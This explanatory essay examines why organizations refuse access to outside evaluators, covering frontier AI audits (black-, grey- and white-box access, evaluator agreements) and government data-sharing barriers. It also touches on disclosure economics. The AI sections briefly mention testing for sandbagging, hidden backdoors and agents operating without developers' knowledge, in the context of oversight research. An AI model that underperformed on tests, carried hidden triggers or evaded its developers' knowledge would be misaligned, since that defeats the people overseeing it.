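# Why organizations withhold access from external evaluators, and what has overcome it

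## What outside evaluators ask for and who decides

An external evaluator is a person or body outside an organization that tests the organization's claims and reports on them. Examples include accountants who check a company's books and economists who use a ministry's records to find out whether a job-training scheme helped people find work. More recently, a few groups have begun evaluating frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train and mostly run on their own computers. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, measures what AI systems can do when they work alone for long stretches. Apollo Research looks for deceptive behavior in models, and the UK government has its own AI Security Institute.

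All of these evaluators need the cooperation of a holder, the organization that controls the data, records or model they want to examine. They can vouch only for the parts of a system they see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that properly interpreting an audit's result requires knowing what access the auditors had.

### Audits, studies and inspections

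*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines three terms that people use loosely. Verification is confirming one specific claim, such as a figure for the computing power that went into a model. Evaluation is anything that measures the properties of a system or of the company running it. An audit is a systematic examination by a qualified party, which gives assurance that stated information is accurate or that an organization meets a standard. An auditor therefore needs something to check against, such as a regulation or the company's own safety policy.

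Suppose a developer states that its new model gives a novice no real help in making a pathogen. An auditor would take the developer's safety policy, check that staff ran the tests it requires, and judge whether the results support the statement. A researcher might test the same model for something the developer never raised, such as whether it performs worse when a prompt looks like a test, and would publish the method so that others could repeat it. A regulator's inspector might look at the same documents as the auditor, but has the legal power to demand them. These differences matter most when the developer refuses access, because a researcher then has to find another topic and an auditor can decline to sign, while an inspector can seek a penalty.

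This distinction lay behind a dispute in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges is right about authority, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. But evaluators without legal power can still learn things of value, and METR's work on Anthropic's internal documents, described below, is evidence that they do.

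"External testing" in a company's announcement can also mean very different amounts of work. In 2024 the blog AI Lab Watch contrasted red-teaming, in which a few subject experts each spend perhaps ten hours trying to provoke dangerous behavior, with model evaluation, in which specialists run test suites that took them something like 10,000 hours to build. In a third arrangement, the developer runs the experiments and outsiders review them. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, its staff trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as they could make them. Outside reviewers criticized the method and the results, and their comments changed the procedure. OpenAI used this arrangement because few outsiders have the infrastructure to run such experiments, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

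### What each kind of access lets an evaluator find

An evaluator with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. That is enough to measure what the model can do. METR, for example, gives models software tasks and estimates how long a task they can complete, measured by the time it would take a human. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because the results come from the actual system and match how it would behave in use.

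What an evaluator can learn depends heavily on which version of the model they get. OpenAI has given biology and cybersecurity testers versions with and without safety measures. A tester who has both can tell whether a model lacks a dangerous skill or has one that the safety measures block.

Black-box testing cannot cover every possible input. Casper and colleagues point out that it is unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch a model to different behavior, because an evaluator would have to stumble on the trigger. A modest step beyond black-box access is to share the raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning text that a model writes before its answer and that developers usually hide or summarize. OpenAI gave several outside groups this text so that they could spot sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test), which the final answers alone might not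 have revealed.

Grey-box access gives the evaluator a partial view of the model's workings, such as token probabilities, which are the model's numerical scores for each possible next piece of text. If a model refuses a hundred versions of a harmful request, the refusals look the same from outside, but the probabilities can show which wordings make a compliant answer more likely, so the evaluator knows which to pursue.

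Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples the evaluator chooses, lets the evaluator test what the model could do if someone drew the ability out of it. Access to token probabilities is not enough for this. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning under white-box access and also under the lightest form of grey-box access, in which the evaluator works on the model through a controlled system. METR, then named ARC Evals, was not able to fine-tune GPT-4 when it tested the model in 2023. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* reproduces a passage from that time saying that ARC would need to test the final version of the model and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge GPT-4's risky capabilities.

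White-box access is full access to a model's weights (the numbers learned in training), its architecture and its activations (the values it computes between input and output). There are few public examples of outsiders using it on a closed frontier model, so the example here is of a technique. Casper and colleagues note that a system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning internally, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on just those cases. An auditor with the weights can look for the biased reasoning directly.

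The lightest form of grey-box access, which Casper and colleagues name "de facto white-box" access, stops just short of this. The evaluator runs any analysis on the model through the controlled system but cannot copy it. In their comparison of techniques, this arrangement permits every test of the model that full white-box access permits. The only thing missing is the ability to take the weights away. (Researchers have since proposed a three-step scale, AL1 to AL3, for stating model access more exactly.)

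Some questions are more about the company than the model, and an evaluator needs documents and access to staff to answer them. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it received existing internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Such access can reveal differences from what a company says publicly. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version of the same document, where its central estimate was just under two and it called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

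In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. Evaluators could not have settled that by prompting the model, because its answers cannot establish how fast a company's research is moving.

The timing of access matters as well as its depth. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a model's last checkpoint, or saved version, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because companies use models internally long before release and some of the worst failures could happen during that time.

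### Why the developer decides

A closed model runs on computers that its developer owns or rents, so outsiders can reach it only through the interface the developer offers. Any access beyond the public product has therefore required a private agreement. Brundage and colleagues, surveying practice at the end of 2025, found that developers wrote these agreements case by case, rarely made the terms public, and could influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and what was published. Participation was voluntary, and most evaluators had only the access that any customer had.

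OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts with outside evaluators. By default, the company provides models that it intends to release, and it offers deeper access when an evaluation requires it. Evaluators must obtain written approval before publishing. "Confidential information" includes the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement, so an evaluator may need permission even to explain the conditions it worked under. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it has allowed several critical-risk assessments to be published. But outsiders cannot tell whether the approval process suppresses a little or nothing at all.

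In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for a joint study of whether AI agents could start operating without their developers' knowledge. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier agreements, but they could leave the study at any point without METR announcing it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the need for good working relationships shaped this design, and that the team held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor central. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for such work. That removes one source of pressure, but METR still depends on companies inviting it back.

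Other safety researchers have shown the same caution. *Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 essay, examines the gap between what insiders and outsiders can use. In the discussion under it, one participant wanted evaluators to keep quiet about special access so that companies would not face a queue of similar requests, since everyone was relying on the companies' goodwill. Others thought it a serious mistake for safety organizations to hold back complaints on the companies' behalf. The essay also explains that access matters more now because, in late June 2026, the public could not buy the use of the strongest internal models at any price, so outsiders could no longer test the released product instead.

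Access has nonetheless deepened a great deal in a short time. In 2023 and 2024 outside testing mostly meant sending prompts through an API, the interface by which other software uses a model, often only after release. METR tested GPT-4 and an early Claude model in the first half of 2023, but its own dated list shows no further evaluation until August 2024. AI Lab Watch reported that Google DeepMind shared Gemini 1.5 Pro with outside groups before release, but only with its safety training in place and without permission to fine-tune. In 2025 evaluators gained access to chains of thought and internal documents, and the four-company study followed. By autumn 2026 a METR team had what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls employee-like access, while OpenAI had agreed to take in staff from four outside organizations on narrower terms. OpenAI set those terms itself, which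 is why Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, both welcomed the step as unforced and criticized it for falling short of what the company's chief executive had promised.

### The comparison with government records

Researchers asked government departments for tax, health and school records long before anyone asked to inspect a language model, and the two requests have a similar structure. The department pays for the staff who find the records, clean them and strip out names. Its officials take the blame if something leaks or if the analysis shows a program failed. Most of the benefit goes to the researchers, other departments and the people whom a better program would serve.

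Developers face a similar trade-off. Anthropic said its early work with METR required significant scientific and engineering support, although AI Lab Watch doubted that simply sharing API access could be so hard. Early access also makes leaks of product plans or examples of model misbehavior more likely. The benefits go largely to customers, insurers and investors, who get information they could not have gathered themselves, and to rival developers, who learn from the findings. Brundage and colleagues argue that the developer can benefit too, by catching a fault before it becomes an expensive incident or winning a government contract on the strength of an audit. But they concede that if only some companies take part, the responsible ones bear burdens that the others avoid. Because an organization in this position can have reason to refuse access even with nothing to hide, refusal alone is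 poor evidence of a cover-up.

The most obvious limit of this comparison is that AI developers, unlike health ministries, have rivals who could use their files to overtake them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The solutions that worked for public records mostly protect the people in the records. They were not designed to keep research methods from rivals, and some may do so poorly.

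A model can also be stolen. Stolen tax files can do terrible harm to the people named in them, but someone who copies a model's weights has the product itself and can train the safeguards out of it. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* observes, the stronger the access, the closer an auditor comes to being able to rebuild the system. The risk from evaluators is real. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, trying without success to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes that no sensitive information got out and regards both incidents as near-misses. The risk of theft is a reason to control copying, but most of the tests that Casper and colleagues describe do not require a copy to leave the developer's premises.

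The last difference is who can overrule a refusal. A legislature can summon the minister responsible for a public body, cut the body's budget or order it to release the records. A company answers to its owners and existing law, and it can lobby over new laws before they pass. In 2021, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Google told it that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

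## Why government bodies refuse to share data

Officials refuse or ignore many requests for government records, including requests from other parts of their own government. The American and British governments have both tried to find out why, mostly by asking the officials.

### The surveys and interviews

The broadest of these efforts began in March 2016, when Congress created the Commission on Evidence-Based Policymaking. Its 15 members had to work out how federal agencies could use the records they already hold to judge whether their programs work. The Commission surveyed 209 federal offices and heard 49 witnesses, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2017* (2017), a report on the bill that followed. The Commission concluded that the data needed for an evaluation are often unavailable, and that even where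 data exist, agencies lack the resources and expertise to evaluate their programs well.

The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, reanalyzed the survey answers in 2018, and its summary appears in The GovLab's *Barriers to Using Government Data* (2018). The reanalysis confirmed the legal and regulatory barriers the Commission had reported. Offices in virtually every policy field had trouble using data, and they described federal tax information as especially hard to get. They mostly saw their own data as serving a narrow purpose rather than as material for evaluations. Some offices said they lacked the resources for such work, but offices still commonly shared or linked at least some data. A shortage of resources therefore probably explains which requests an office takes on better than it explains a blanket refusal.

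In Britain, the Cabinet Office and the Treasury surveyed practitioners about working across departments. Of those surveyed, 63% said technical problems made it hard to share data effectively, and 62% saw departments' unwillingness to share as a major problem. These figures come from UKAuthority, a public-sector technology news site, which took them from a National Audit Office report. UKAuthority gives no sample size, so the one-point difference means little. The practitioners were describing departments in general, whereas officials interviewed about their own work talk more about law, risk and workload.

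*Motivations for and barriers to data sharing* (Busby, Mason and colleagues, 2020) used 19 interviews and 12 documents to examine why few public bodies were using the data-sharing powers in the Digital Economy Act 2017. The study was done for the British ministry then responsible for digital policy. The powers are a legal gateway, meaning they permit a holder to share data but do not oblige it to. *Encouraging inter-regulator data sharing* (Sanderson, Banks and colleagues, 2015) describes what regulators thought helped or hindered the exchange of business data. It draws on 42 meetings that a Cambridge team held in the summer of 2014, mostly with regulators, 60 of whom took part.

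ADR UK's *Report applies behavioural insights to cross-government data sharing* (2020) describes a study by the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public policy. The team used interviews and a review of research on behavior to sort the barriers into two types: limited resources, such as computing capacity and staff time, and officials' judgment of risk, reward and uncertainty, including mistaken beliefs about the law.

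These samples lean toward people who favor sharing, so all of them probably underrepresent the officials who refuse most firmly. Everyone Busby and colleagues interviewed worked with data, and the researchers warn that other officials may value data less. ADR UK, which commissioned the behavioral study, exists to get government records linked for research. America's DataHub Consortium (2026) interviewed 12 senior federal officials, state leaders and policy experts, but asked mainly about the data that policymakers need and struggle to find, which is the requester's side of the problem.

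### Eight reasons for refusing

The studies, and some evidence that does not depend on officials' accounts, point to eight reasons. The ratings below are judgments of how well the evidence supports each reason as a real cause of refusal, not how often officials mention it.

| Reason | What troubles the holder | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legal uncertainty | Staff are not sure the law allows the release | Strong: surveys and interviews agree in both countries |
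| Blame without credit | A leak could bring fines and disgrace, while a useful study earns the holder little | Fairly strong: several interview studies, all about expected penalties |
| Cost and staff time | Preparing records takes people away from other work | Strong: large surveys as well as interviews |
| Poor data quality | The records are inconsistent or hard to match | Moderate: practitioners and auditors describe the same faults |
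| Fear of misinterpretation | Outsiders may misread what the records mean | Weak: mostly indirect |
| Fear of unwelcome findings | The study may embarrass the holder | Moderate: officials rarely mention it, but two field experiments point to it |
| Loss of control | The holder can no longer decide how others use the data | Weak to moderate: expert judgment and some interviews |
| Distrust of the requester | The holder doubts the outsider's competence or motives | Moderate: interviews agree, with little measurement |

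### Law and blame

British public bodies have no general power to share data. As Sanderson and colleagues explain, each body has to find a power in a statute or argue that its functions imply one. For personal information it then has to consider data protection law, human rights, the law of confidence and any statute that forbids the release. A regulator may not know which rules apply to a record about a plumber who trades alone, because the record describes both a business and an identifiable person.

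American officials have similar complaints. In 2014 the White House budget office wrote guidance for agencies because of a perception that the rules on non-public data were complicated and burdensome (OMB, 2014). Seven years later, a working group of the council of agencies' chief data officers was still describing legal and compliance regimes that often conflict (Federal CDO Council, 2021).

Some of the uncertainty comes from mistakes about the law. Busby and colleagues found officials who were confused about whether they needed people's consent under the GDPR, the European data protection law that Britain had adopted. Others wanted the government to add Scottish organizations to the list of bodies that could use the new powers, though those organizations were already on it. But some legal obstacles are real. The powers excluded health and social care data after medical bodies objected that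 sharing patients' records without consent could undermine doctors' duty of confidentiality. An official who tells an interviewer that the law forbids sharing may be right, mistaken, or using the law as an excuse, and the interviewer usually can't tell which.

The uncertainty matters more because officials expect to be punished for a mistake. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law in Britain and can fine organizations that break it. Officials told Busby and colleagues that they feared these fines and the damage to their reputation. One said that "everyone obviously takes the most cautious view possible" because of what could happen to the organization and to the individuals who handle the data. The Cambridge regulators thought the penalties were out of proportion to the law's aims, and Sanderson and colleagues concluded that this perception appeared to discourage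 sharing.

Officials gain little from sharing data that would make the risk worthwhile. The Federal CDO Council working group found that reluctant agencies often ask, "What's in it for me?" After their survey, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office similarly concluded that the British government had further to go in rewarding staff who collaborate. Refusing can therefore be the sensible choice for an official even when sharing would be better for the public. The interviews show how much punishment officials expect, which may be much more than they would actually receive.

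### Work and poor records

To share data, staff have to find the records, remove names, document what each field means, and check that no one can still be identified from the results. Many agencies are short of people who can do this. GAO (2021), the audit office of the US Congress, surveyed about 4,000 federal managers in 2020, and 56% responded. On most questions about capacity to produce evidence, only about a third to a half of respondents said their agencies had it. Managers whose agencies do little of this work may have been less likely to respond, so the true figures could be lower.

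British officials told Busby and colleagues that money for data work was scarce and insecure, and that departments diverted it to whatever seemed more urgent, with Brexit as the usual example. Small departments and local authorities had the least to spare. Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation (2023) described a possible future in which support for sharing breaks down and government loses the progress it has made.

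Large, well-staffed organizations may also decide that sharing data is not worth the cost. Sanderson and colleagues describe a gap between data-rich and data-poor regulators. Data-rich regulators already have the power to obtain what they need, so they gain little from an exchange and tend to doubt that the benefits justify the expense. They may also worry that others will use a shared system without helping to pay for it. These regulators can already afford to share, so a larger budget would not necessarily change their decision.

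Lack of resources is the best documented of the practical reasons, but it is also the most comfortable one to give, because saying that the team is busy isn't embarrassing. Commenting on the behavioral study, ADR UK's director, Emma Gordon, said that key people in government mostly appreciated the potential of linked data but did not all feel able to deliver it with the resources, expertise and priorities they had. That may well be true, but officials who would prefer not to share would probably say the same, and ADR UK has an interest in this explanation because it offers departments extra resources and expert staff.

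Poorly organized records also make data more work to share. An official described the attempt to make metadata (the descriptions of what a dataset contains) consistent across government as "a real horrendous mess". Departments may lack a common identifier for matching a person's records in two systems. Their staff use different terms and units for the same thing, and information the department is allowed to share is sometimes mixed with information it isn't.

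This helps explain an apparent disagreement about technology. Goerge's *Barriers to Accessing State Data and Approaches to Addressing Them*, an essay on American state governments, argues that technical problems are now easy to address and that the most difficult barriers are legal and ethical issues and agencies' control over their own data. Yet 63% of the British practitioners named technical problems. Goerge is writing about security, computing power and the internet, which have improved greatly, but those improvements do not correct years of inconsistent records. The National Audit Office, by contrast, recommended common standards, better data quality and action on aging computer systems.

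Officials who know that their records are bad also have reason to fear that an outsider will misread them. For example, a job center might mark a case as closed when a person finds work, moves away or dies. A researcher who assumes that every closed case is a new job will overestimate the center's success, and a different wrong assumption could make the center look like a failure. Sanderson and colleagues report that understanding data collected by somebody else is among the main difficulties described in the research literature. But this does not show that officials withhold data because they fear it will be misread, and there is little evidence that they do.

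### Control and trust

Better technology and clearer law would not remove the concern about control that Goerge describes. An agency that holds the only copy of a dataset can choose which questions get answered, see results before anyone else and ask for something in return. It loses much of this control once it shares a copy. Goerge therefore recommends partnerships in which the agency gets useful research back. Sanderson and colleagues likewise cite work on fraud suggesting that lasting arrangements probably need some kind of exchange. Both are informed judgments, and neither establishes how many refusals are motivated by control.

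A public body's willingness to share data also seems to depend on who influences it. In a dissertation based on a 2016 survey of 500 small and medium-sized American cities, Fusi found that the influence of government agencies limited access to data, while the influence of civil society increased it. A survey taken at one time cannot establish the cause, but the result suggests that access depends on more than law and budgets.

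Distrust of the requester is easier to document. Officials told Busby and colleagues that they struggled to persuade partner organizations that a proposed arrangement was safe and lawful, so agreements could take a long time or collapse. The Cambridge team found that successful sharing usually grew out of existing relationships. The sensitivity of material does not by itself determine how willing a holder is to share it. Regulators passed on individual pieces of intelligence about suspected crimes more easily than large datasets of simple facts, although leaked intelligence would often do more harm. This may be partly because data protection law has exemptions for crime and a single tip takes less work to send than a dataset, but intelligence staff in different regulators also had well-established networks.

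### One request on its way through a department

These reasons come from different people in the same organization. For example, an economist who wants to know whether a British job-training scheme raised participants' earnings needs the department's list of participants and the tax authority's record of what they earned afterwards. The request might take the route below, though the order and job titles vary between departments.

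The request probably goes first to the manager who runs the scheme. This manager knows the records best and has the most to lose from the result, since a finding of no effect could lose the scheme its budget and the manager a promotion. The manager can refuse without a formal decision, by leaving the email unanswered or replying that the scheme is still changing and an evaluation would be premature.

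If the manager agrees, the head of the data team has to assign someone to prepare the file, taking them away from work a minister has asked for. The team may also discover that half the participants lack a usable identifier, which is embarrassing to admit. It will probably say it can't provide the data this year.

A lawyer then has to find a legal power that covers the release. One of Busby and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that local authorities often read the same laws differently, so the lawyer may know that colleagues elsewhere have approved something similar and still be unsure. The lawyer also risks more by wrongly approving a release, which is a serious professional error, than by wrongly blocking one, which delays a study. The data protection officer faces much the same choice, and a release that goes wrong could lead to an investigation. The officer can also approve the request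 but make the data useless for the study, for example by removing the dates on which people joined the scheme, which the economist needs to compare earnings before and after.

Finally, a senior official has to sign, and will be held responsible if the data leaks. The official may also have to warn the minister about an awkward result. Even then, the economist has only half of the data. The tax authority holds the other half and has its own lawyers and data staff. It did not design the training scheme, so it bears a risk for a study that will mainly benefit another department.

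A request can fail even if none of these people is especially obstructive. If six people each approve four requests out of five, and each decides independently, only about a quarter of requests get through all six. The economist may receive just a short letter that mentions legal concerns, though the lawyer's objection may have been minor and the manager may have welcomed it as a reason to refuse.

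### The reason officials are least likely to give

Almost all of this evidence comes from officials describing their own or their colleagues' motives. This is a serious weakness, because an official can blame an unclear law or a small budget without embarrassment, but would find it much harder to tell a government researcher that they are withholding data because it might show that the program doesn't work.

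Program managers have good reason for this fear. Ron Haskins, who co-chaired the Commission, told Congress that most American social programs have modest effects or none on the problems they are meant to address (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Recommendations of the Commission on Evidence-Based Policymaking*, 2018). D.A.R.E., a drug education program, ran in more than three-quarters of American schools at its peak, but evaluations in the 1990s and 2000s showed that it did not reduce long-term drug use among teenagers. Its organizers eventually responded by replacing long lectures with practice in making decisions. But a manager who agrees to a rigorous study should expect a disappointing result and cannot count on keeping the program afterwards.

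A favorable finding can also embarrass officials if it contradicts their policy. At the same hearing, Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, referred to reports that the White House had suppressed an internal study because it showed refugees bringing the country a net benefit of more than $63 billion. The administration wanted to admit fewer refugees. The accusation came from a political opponent who was relying on press reports.

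Fear of what the data might reveal hardly appears in the interview studies. Busby and colleagues list risk aversion, complexity and weak leadership among the key barriers, but not this fear. This is partly because the data-sharing powers studied mostly help public bodies find households that qualify for assistance, such as a discount on heating bills, rather than assess anyone's performance. Interviewees may also have held back. Sanderson and colleagues offered theirs anonymity as far as possible, but none made it a condition of speaking. Many were willing to be quoted by name, so they probably said nothing that would damage them.

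Government bodies may be less willing to work with researchers when a request draws attention to how they are performing. *Which Police Departments Want Reform?* (Goerger, Mummolo and Westwood, 2022) reports two field experiments that sent 2,944 American police agencies a sincere offer to discuss a free research partnership, with the wording varied at random. In New Jersey, where the researchers contacted 462 agencies, about 13% of those that received the basic message agreed. Among agencies that were also told how they ranked in the state on the use of force per officer, only around 4% agreed.

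The researchers then repeated the experiment in 47 other states with a different measure, the share of violent crimes that ended in an arrest and a charge. They paired agencies of similar size within each state and told one agency in each pair its ranking. Mentioning the ranking reduced agreement by about eight points. The researchers had expected a weaker effect among agencies with good rankings, but it appeared even among the best performers. This makes some sense if a good score last year doesn't prevent an outsider from finding problems next year.

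The agencies may have had reasons other than fear of bad results. Goerger and colleagues point out that a ranking in a first message may have looked presumptuous, as though the researchers had judged the agency before learning anything about it. Some chiefs may have thought the measure was poor and decided that the researchers were not competent to help. These reasons are closer to distrust of the requester and fear of misinterpretation, and the experiments cannot separate them from fear of bad results. The experiments also measured only willingness to talk, and police forces may be more wary of outsiders than a statistics office would be. Even so, the same offer of free help became much less attractive when it included a measure of performance. Uncertainty about the law and a lack of staff cannot explain that difference, because both groups of agencies faced those problems equally.

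The New Jersey experiment also tested a common remedy by promising some agencies that publications would not name them. This made no detectable difference to whether they agreed. Goerger and colleagues suggest that agencies may not have found the promise credible, since they had only the researchers' word for it.

An agency's actual performance did not predict its answer either. Agencies with worse records on crime or shootings were no more likely to decline than the others. Most agencies never explicitly refused. Across both experiments, 319 said yes, 238 gave some other answer, and 2,387, or about four in five, did not reply.

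## How to tell whether a holder cannot share or does not want to

An organization that cannot release its records may send an evaluator the same letter about legal concerns as one that does not want to. A refusal is sincere if the holder would share once the obstacle it names was removed, and pretextual if it would then find another reason to refuse. Many refusals are partly sincere and partly pretextual, as with the department described above.

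An evaluator's next step depends on why a holder is withholding access. Legal advice or a secure computer may be all that a holder needs if it wants to share, but neither will persuade one that fears the result. Evaluators cannot see motives directly, but they can work out when a holder gains by avoiding evaluation and then check whether its behavior fits that motive.

### Why officials may prefer ignorance

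In *Reforms as Experiments*, the psychologist Campbell (1969) wrote that politicians present reforms as certain to work, so later evidence of failure counts against them. He called administrators who had committed themselves to a program's success in advance "trapped". Since large improvements are hard to achieve with the means usually provided, he thought most administrators were wise to allow only evaluations whose results they could control.

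Campbell's main example is a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut. After a record number of traffic deaths in 1955, Governor Abraham Ribicoff enforced the speed limits severely. Deaths fell from 324 to 284 in a year, and Ribicoff announced that the program had saved 40 lives. But deaths had risen and fallen by similar amounts in earlier years, and they were likely to fall after a record year anyway. Campbell concluded that the crackdown had done some good, though chance probably explained part of the fall. Nothing suggests that Ribicoff hid the earlier figures, but hiding them would have made the result look more impressive.

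Campbell wanted politicians to commit themselves to a problem instead of a solution. An administrator who promises to try one policy for five years, and then another if nothing improves, can accept evidence that the first has failed. He also wanted researchers to stop evaluating individual administrators, because he expected officials to sabotage any measurements that threatened them. His evidence was anecdotal. The police experiments described earlier are better evidence, because agencies became less willing to talk when the offer mentioned their own ranking.

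In *It pays to be ignorant*, Pritchett (2002) argues that advocates, the people who champion a program and compete for money to run it, usually do better to spend money on promotion than on a rigorous trial. Their core supporters need little persuading, and the general public will pay if the benefits sound large enough. Only a small group of skeptics insists on a trial. A trial is a good investment for an exceptionally effective program, but for most others an honest estimate would be less impressive than the advocate's publicity and could lead to the program losing its budget. Even a program that works can face this risk if it works less well than the public has heard.

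Pritchett built this model to explain why governments carry out so few rigorous evaluations, so their scarcity is not independent evidence for the model. The scarcity also has more innocent explanations. An essay in Boston Review points out that much of the benefit of a study goes to people outside the agency that pays for it, and that staff at bodies such as the World Bank are rewarded for getting programs running but get little credit for learning whether they work. An agency with those incentives would neglect evaluation even if it did not fear the results.

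### When silence is bad news

Two economists showed in 1981 that, under ideal conditions, a holder that already knows how good its program is cannot hide a bad result by saying nothing. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller can state a minimum number or say nothing, but cannot lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty. This holds even if the seller is a monopolist who will never meet the buyers again.

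Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who can withhold facts but not misreport them. Buyers respond with what he calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything.

Suppose each holder's program has a quality score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. If all the holders stay silent, the audience values each program at the average, 50, so any holder with a score above 50 gains by disclosing it. Once they do, the average among the silent holders falls to 25, so everyone above 25 discloses too. This continues until every holder except the worst has disclosed.

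The argument holds only if proof is free and the audience knows when a holder is withholding something. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can check cheaply, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor. Proving that a job-training scheme works is more like proving the doctor's claim.

Now suppose that disclosure costs the holder *c* points, to cover staff time, legal risk and anything rivals might learn. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford slides, gives the condition for the cut-off score *T*, at which a holder is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent:

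*T* − *c* = the average score of all holders below *T*

If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, that average is *T*/2, so *T* − *c* = *T*/2 and *T* = 2*c*. The table shows the results for several values of *c*. In the last two rows, the audience is no longer fully skeptical, because half of it assumes that a silent holder is average.

| Cost of disclosure | Audience | Cut-off score | Share of holders silent | Their true average |
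|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All skeptical | 0 | Almost none | 0 |
| 10 | All skeptical | 20 | One-fifth | 10 |
| 30 | All skeptical | 60 | Three-fifths | 30 |
| 50 | All skeptical | 100 | Everyone | 50 |
| 0 | Half assume 50 | About 33 | One-third | About 17 |
| 10 | Half assume 50 | About 47 | Just under half | About 23 |

When disclosure takes away 30 points, a holder with a score of 55 stays silent even though its program is better than average, because disclosing would leave it with 25 points and the audience values silent holders at 30. A refusal is therefore much stronger evidence of a poor result when the holder would lose little by sharing than when it would lose a lot. If disclosure takes away 50 points, a refusal is no evidence at all, because everyone refuses.

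Smith also points out that a holder in this position would prefer to commit to never disclosing. At a cost of 10, four-fifths of holders disclose, and the average across all holders is 42 points after costs, compared with 50 if none disclosed. An organization may therefore adopt a blanket rule against outside access just to save money, before it has any results to hide. An evaluator who meets such a rule should find out when the holder adopted it, because a rule adopted shortly after a disappointing internal study is much more suspicious.

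In the table's fifth row, disclosure is free but a third of holders still say nothing. Half the audience values a silent holder at 50 and the other half at *T*/2, so silence is worth 25 + *T*/4 on average. A holder at the cut-off does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so this average equals *T*, which gives a cut-off of about 33. The credulous half of the audience, which assumes 50, bears the loss because it values silent holders at roughly three times their true average.

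Real audiences seem too trusting of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which a sender could choose whether to show private information to a receiver. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were correct. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Such feedback is scarce outside a laboratory, because people seldom learn what a silent organization was hiding. Organizations can also give a respectable reason for their silence, which may make audiences even more trusting.

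A holder may also be silent because it has no result to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even information that would not affect their company's future earnings. One explanation, which Smith sets out, is that managers with bad news can hide among those who have no information and cannot prove it. Suppose that a fifth of holders have never measured their program, disclosure is free, and the audience is fully skeptical. Holders with a score below about 31 will then conceal it. About 45% of the silent holders will have nothing to disclose, and the other 55% will be hiding a poor result.

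An official who has never commissioned a study can truthfully say that there are no results, which is another reason not to commission one. An evaluator should therefore ask whether results exist before asking to see them. Old contracts and budget lines may show that someone paid for a study, and a false answer to a direct question is riskier for an official than silence. An AI developer whose published safety policy requires certain tests would find it hard to claim it has no results.

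Smith mentions a common criticism of these models, that how much a holder loses by disclosing should depend on how good the holder is. An AI developer with the best training methods could have both excellent results and the most to lose if rivals learned how it got them, so its silence would not point to poor quality. Company managers also disclose bad news more often than the models predict, perhaps because they want a reputation for candor or fear lawsuits. The numbers are useful for seeing the direction of each factor's effect, but not for estimating how many real refusals are pretexts.

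### Removing the obstacle

The most direct test of a stated reason is to remove it and ask again. Richarson's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001) summarizes work by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showing that the cut-off for disclosure rises with the fixed cost of disclosing, so lowering that cost should lead more holders to share. In the example above, reducing the cost from 30 to 10 lowers the cut-off from 60 to 20. Two-thirds of the silent holders should start to share, and the average score of those who still refuse should drop from 30 to 10. This is a prediction from a model, and the real costs of sharing are much harder to measure.

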